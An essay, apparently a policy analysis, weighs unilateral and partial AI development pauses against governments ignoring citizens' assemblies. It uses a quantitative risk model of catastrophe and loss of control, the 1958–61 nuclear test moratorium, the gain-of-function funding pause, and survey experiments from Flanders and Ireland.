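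A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely. In the simplified version, it only has to move at a fifth of its old speed, because the follower's own research is no faster than that. But the gap still shrinks, which would leave the leader less time to react to a surprise.

### What a lone pause does to the danger

Gan also estimates the chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The estimate covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months for the leader at full speed.

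| | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and gives the spare computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% | not given |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

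In the first column, a pause by the leader alone is almost as good as a joint one (29% against 27%). If that were right, a rival's refusal to join would make the result two percentage points worse, and getting China to agree would matter much less than most people in this debate suppose.

I don't think it can support that conclusion, because two assumptions produce most of the result. One is that the leader spends the year on safety research, using the half of its computing power that was doing capability research. Safety research then moves about 2.2 times as fast as usual, and by Gan's formulas a year of this cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly 90%. If the leader instead gives that computing power to its customers, it loses its lead and the chance of catastrophe is 71%. So a pause that only stops training achieves little in this model.

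The other assumption is that the first country to reach the end of the period removes the danger from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other country's. Gan acknowledges that this is an assumption, not a result of the model. Without it, the follower continues its own dangerous development after the leader has finished, learning about safety at half the leader's rate. The lone pause then leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, which is hardly better than racing.

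If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the 94% would fall to 62%. If the follower instead kept its own slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the figure would fall to 47%. A developer that stops alone therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research, including with the rival it worries about.

Twelve months is also the longest the leader can pause without losing its lead, so it restarts just as the follower draws level. A leader that thought it had 12 months but had only ten would restart in second place. Better security would provide some margin. If it halved the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 18%.

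All these figures assume that the leader's own programme, at full speed, has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. If the dangerous period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the best lone pause would leave a 49% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%. None of the figures account for who ends up in control, which many governments care about at least as much as the risk of catastrophe.

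### Rules that protect one country and endanger everyone

A government that can't persuade its rival to slow down may still regulate its own developers. Gan tests two such rules. The first sets a monthly risk ceiling, slowing development just enough to keep the danger below a set level and moving the freed computing power into safety. The second requires developers to do their research with an AI model from some months earlier.

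| | Leader's programme considered alone | Both programmes, with the follower racing |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 75% | 80% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% |
| Research with an older model | 68% | 87% |

Each rule makes the leader's programme safer but the world more dangerous. The rules slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most capable and the monthly danger is highest. The follower can then catch up, so two very dangerous programmes run at once. Under the risk ceiling, the follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

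A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period does much better. If the leader put 5% of its computing power into capability research throughout, and 25% into safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 41%. Cutting capability research further to 0.85%, roughly the least that keeps the leader in front, would raise the chance to 67%, with almost all of that danger coming from the follower.

This is awkward for regulators, who want rules that tighten as systems get more dangerous, and for Amodei, whose proposed waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one is a rule of the second kind. But Gan's result is for one particular lag, and a 14-day wait would presumably have a much smaller effect in either direction. The result also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger and that the follower never slows. If the follower adopted the same rule, the objection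 would mostly disappear.

### The chips that pile up

Another objection applies even to a pause that everyone joins. Factories keep making chips during the pause, so developers resume training with far more computing power than before. On this argument, AI would then advance in a sudden leap instead of steadily, giving people less time to react.

We can use Gan's model to calculate how big the leap would be. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so each year of waiting doubles research speed. The table shows how long the leader would take to make the same 18 months' worth of progress after an initial pause.

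| Length of pause | Time for the same progress afterwards | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause would delay the final system by only about five months. After a three-year pause, progress that would otherwise have taken a year and a half would take less than four months.

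Even so, longer joint pauses are safer in the model, with a 2.3% chance of catastrophe after 36 months if the first country to finish ends the danger. But the model assumes that the danger of building something new depends on how much more capable the system becomes, not how fast. Building is therefore no riskier when a leap takes 3.6 months than when the same progress takes 18, and the faster leap leaves fewer months in which to run systems at each dangerous level. People who make the chip argument believe the opposite, that speed is dangerous because problems appear faster than people can fix them. The model shows how large the leap is but doesn't settle whether it is dangerous.

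The simplest reply for defenders of a pause is to limit chips as well as training, which also keeps an agreement enforceable for longer. They can also argue that companies would order fewer chips if they couldn't train with them. Gan assumes they would order just as many, but acknowledges that a slowdown could change investment. That depends on what developers expect. Finke points out that developers who are confident an agreement will expire on a fixed date can spend the time beforehand preparing for a burst of development, and the renewal conference gives all interested parties an occasion to lobby.

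Finke would raise the limit on training in a series of steps, each with its own condition, which would divide the leap into smaller increases. This is a good answer for an agreement that ends as planned, but not for one that collapses, because a party that walks out has no reason to follow the steps. The chip argument is therefore strongest against half-adopted pauses. Better data and algorithms, which a cap on computing power doesn't restrict, would make the leap larger.

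### Three years without nuclear tests

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is an example of a pause that ended suddenly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958, when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. They had no treaty or inspections, and each side stopped on the understanding that the others would too.

The nuclear testing moratorium fell short in three of the four ways. France stayed out and exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960, and Soviet leaders complained that a NATO member was testing while they held back. The rules didn't clearly cover very small explosions, so American scientists carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields that their government didn't count as tests. The moratorium also ended before the negotiators had agreed on a treaty. The fourth way, outright secret testing, seems not to have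 been a problem.

Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 to prepare new tests. The Soviet government announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb the next day. It carried out more than fifty tests in just over two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States tested underground within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

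For slowing AI, the discouraging part is that the side that planned to resume had a head start over the side that expected the pause to last. The burst of tests also looks a lot like the leap that critics predict from stored-up chips. But the moratorium kept the two biggest programmes from testing for almost three years, and its collapse didn't end the effort. In August 1963, less than two years after the Soviet tests, the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. (The Cuban missile crisis came in between, so the moratorium can't take much of the credit.)

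The 1963 treaty was itself a partial rule. It left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. The ban did reduce radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public, but it hardly slowed weapons development. A limit on large training runs could likewise do little to slow AI development if developers moved their effort into whatever the limit left out.

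### A pause on money

In October 2014, after several accidents in American government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. Officials asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten of them continue.

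This pause was deliberately limited to research funded by one government, so private and foreign laboratories could continue, and officials had to decide which experiments it covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover the bat coronavirus work that the agency was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American nonprofit. Critics have disputed that decision ever since.

The end of the pause in December 2017 didn't set off anything like the Soviet burst. The scientists weren't racing a rival for a decisive advantage, and unperformed experiments don't accumulate the way chips do. Officials replaced the pause with a review procedure for risky proposals, which examined only a handful of projects. In May 2025 Trump ordered another suspension of funding while officials wrote stricter rules. So a limited pause can end without a burst of activity and leave people willing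 to try again, at least where each participant gives up little by stopping.

The government also used the time to deliberate, though mainly among experts. An advisory board took 19 months to make its recommendations, and the government took another 19 to act on them. An AI pause that lasted until a similar process finished would have to hold for more than three years, a long time at AI's pace in 2026.

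### Do ignored assemblies make people angrier?

Like a pause, public deliberation can fail when it is only half-adopted. If a government asks citizens for advice, and they give up their weekends to provide it, but the government then does something else, people could trust it less than if it had never asked.

Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, tested the idea online by showing invented news stories to 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Some read that an assembly of 50 randomly chosen citizens had recommended two ways to spend an extra €10 million on transport, and that the government had then adopted both, one or neither, depending on the version. Others read that the government had decided without an assembly. Everyone then rated the process, the decision and the government on scales from 1 to 7.

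When the government followed the advice, people rated the process 0.64 points fairer than an ordinary decision and were 0.45 points more willing to accept the result. When it ignored the advice, they rated the process 0.64 points less fair and were 0.53 points less willing to accept the result. Trust in the Flemish government also fell by 0.24 points.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) got a milder result in Ireland. *Scaling Up?* describes how they asked 1,309 people whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week, then told all of them that the decision had gone against their wishes. Some read that a citizens' assembly had considered the question first. People who read that the assembly had also opposed them, and that the final decision followed its advice, rated the process 0.96 points fairer on a 0–10 scale than people who read of no assembly. Those who read that the assembly had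 sided with them but been overruled still rated the process 0.45 points fairer than people who read of no assembly. Whether politicians or referendum voters had overruled the assembly made no clear difference.

Because the scales differ, the table converts the effects into percentages of each scale's full range.

| | Flanders | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed: fairness | +10.7 | +9.6 |
| Advice followed: acceptance | +7.5 | +5.8 |
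| Advice ignored: fairness | −10.7 | +4.5 |
| Advice ignored: acceptance | −8.8 | +1.4 (could be chance) |

The two experiments found similar results for assemblies that governments listen to, but different results when governments don't listen. A later paper, *Mini-publics, (lack of) representativeness, and legitimacy beliefs*, summarises them as showing that the gains can vanish or even reverse in that case, though in Ireland almost half of the gain in fairness survived.

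Three things may explain the difference. The Irish participants were all on the losing side of the decision, and those who read about an ignored assembly had just learned that a group of ordinary citizens agreed with them, which may have comforted them a little. The Irish also know citizens' assemblies well, including some whose advice was not followed, so they may expect less. Finally, everyone in the Irish experiment first read that the decision could go to an assembly. The comparison group therefore knew that their government could have asked citizens and hadn't, which may have made an ordinary decision look worse than usual. That would make the harm from ignoring an assembly look smaller than it is.

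The Flemish sample overrepresented men, older people, graduates and people interested in politics, while the Irish sample underrepresented people with little education or little interest in politics. Both experiments also measured people's reactions to a made-up story within minutes of reading it. On this evidence, ignoring an assembly may modestly harm a government's standing, and probably more in places unfamiliar with assemblies.

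### The usual result is in between

Governments often carry out only some of an assembly's recommendations. In an OECD count of 55 minipublics, cited by Van Dijk and Lefevere, governments carried out all of the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50%, and none in about 10%. In the 39 Spanish processes that Font and colleagues studied, governments carried out all of them in about 10% of cases, some in about 80%, and none in about 10%.

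Flemish participants disliked partial adoption. When the government adopted one of the assembly's two measures, their ratings were 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than for an ordinary decision, depending on the question. Van Dijk and Lefevere call this analysis exploratory. If the result holds, the average effect of assemblies can be estimated by weighting the three outcomes by how often each occurs. Perceived fairness would rise by 0.03 to 0.12 points on average with the OECD's proportions, but fall by 0.12 to 0.26 with the Spanish ones. Holding an assembly and then adopting only its convenient recommendations could therefore slightly reduce public confidence, even if those recommendations are good.

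One explanation is that asking people for their views raises their expectations. Van Dijk and Lefevere describe an earlier experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse in which one player kept $17 of $20 and gave away $3. Recipients who had been allowed to speak beforehand thought the split was less fair than those who had not, though both got $3.

Participants can become frustrated too. In *Participatory Frustration*, Fernandez-Martínez, García-Espín and Jiménez-Sánchez (2019) study six cases in Spanish cities and trace the frustration to inflated expectations, uncorrected design faults, poor results and abrupt endings. They think it is most likely where participation has no secure place in government and depends on short-term electoral calculation. That describes vTaiwan's later years fairly well, and would also describe an assembly on AI that a minister announced during a scandal.

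A government can also use deliberation to put off a decision. Opponents accused the Irish government of doing this when it sent the question of abortion to an assembly in 2016. The law changed anyway, so a politician's wish to delay doesn't always decide the outcome. But delay does more harm with AI. Half-adopted deliberation is worse than none when a minister who already has a bill written needlessly waits six months for an assembly's report before introducing it. If the task horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, it will grow almost threefold during that wait.

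### Comparing the failures

| | Half-adopted slowing | Half-adopted deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | A secret project or a racing rival takes the lead at the most dangerous stage | A useful law comes late and the public trusts the government less |
| Likely case | Some developers delay some work by weeks or months | The government adopts the recommendations that suit it |
| Visibility | High if someone refuses openly, very low if someone cheats | High on paper, but few people look |
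| Second attempt | Harder after a betrayal, though not impossible | Easy to start, but participants and legislators take it less seriously |

The worst case is far more severe for a half-adopted slowdown than for half-adopted public deliberation. A country that discovers a rival's secret AI project too late may have no chance to respond, while a health ministry that ignores its citizens can change its mind the next year. The likely outcomes are much closer in severity, and neither changes the pace of AI much.

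Failure is easier to see with deliberation than with slowing AI, but only if somebody compares an assembly's report with the law. The 175 members of the Dutch national climate assembly, which finished its sessions in September 2025, agreed to stay together for another year to watch what politicians did with their recommendations. *'Your voice has been heard'* reports that they were due to discuss the results with the government and parliament by December 2026. Such follow-up takes little effort and makes failure harder to hide, though the Flemish experiment suggests that publicising a government's refusal also spreads the disappointment.

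Whether the sides would try again after a broken pause depends on the payoffs. Suppose each side initially sees a 60% chance that the other will hold back, and the broken pause lowers that estimate to 30%. A second pause would still make sense under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, which require only a one-in-nine chance. The less generous payoffs, which raised the threshold to one half, would rule it out.

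### Is deliberation the safer failure?

In one sense, deliberation fails more safely than slowing AI, because an ignored assembly almost never makes AI itself more dangerous. But it also leaves AI development on its existing course, and if that course ends in disaster, the assembly will not have prevented it.

In Gan's scenario, racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the risk stays roughly there if a government ignores its citizens. Half-adopted slowing could lower the risk to 29%, if the leader pauses alone and uses the time well, or raise it to 97%, if the leader adopts the risk ceiling while its rival races. If *q* is the chance of the bad version, the average risk is 29 + 68*q* per cent, which is below 80% when *q* is less than three quarters. Somebody who believes this scenario should therefore prefer a badly organised slowdown to a harmless assembly, unless the chance of the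 bad version is above that threshold.

The comparison changes if the danger continues after the first country finishes. The risk is then 99% with racing, 94% with a lone pause and 99% with the risk ceiling. Neither half-adopted strategy helps much, and only something closer to full cooperation on safety does.

Suppose the existing course carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, and half-adopted slowing changes it in the same proportions as in Gan's first case. The good version would reduce the chance to about 0.7%, and the bad version would raise it to about 2.4%. A slowdown could still be worth having, but it would reduce the risk by at most 1.3 percentage points, while delaying medicines, lowering incomes and perhaps losing a lead in AI. A government could reasonably choose to speed up public deliberation instead, because its failures mostly waste participants' time.
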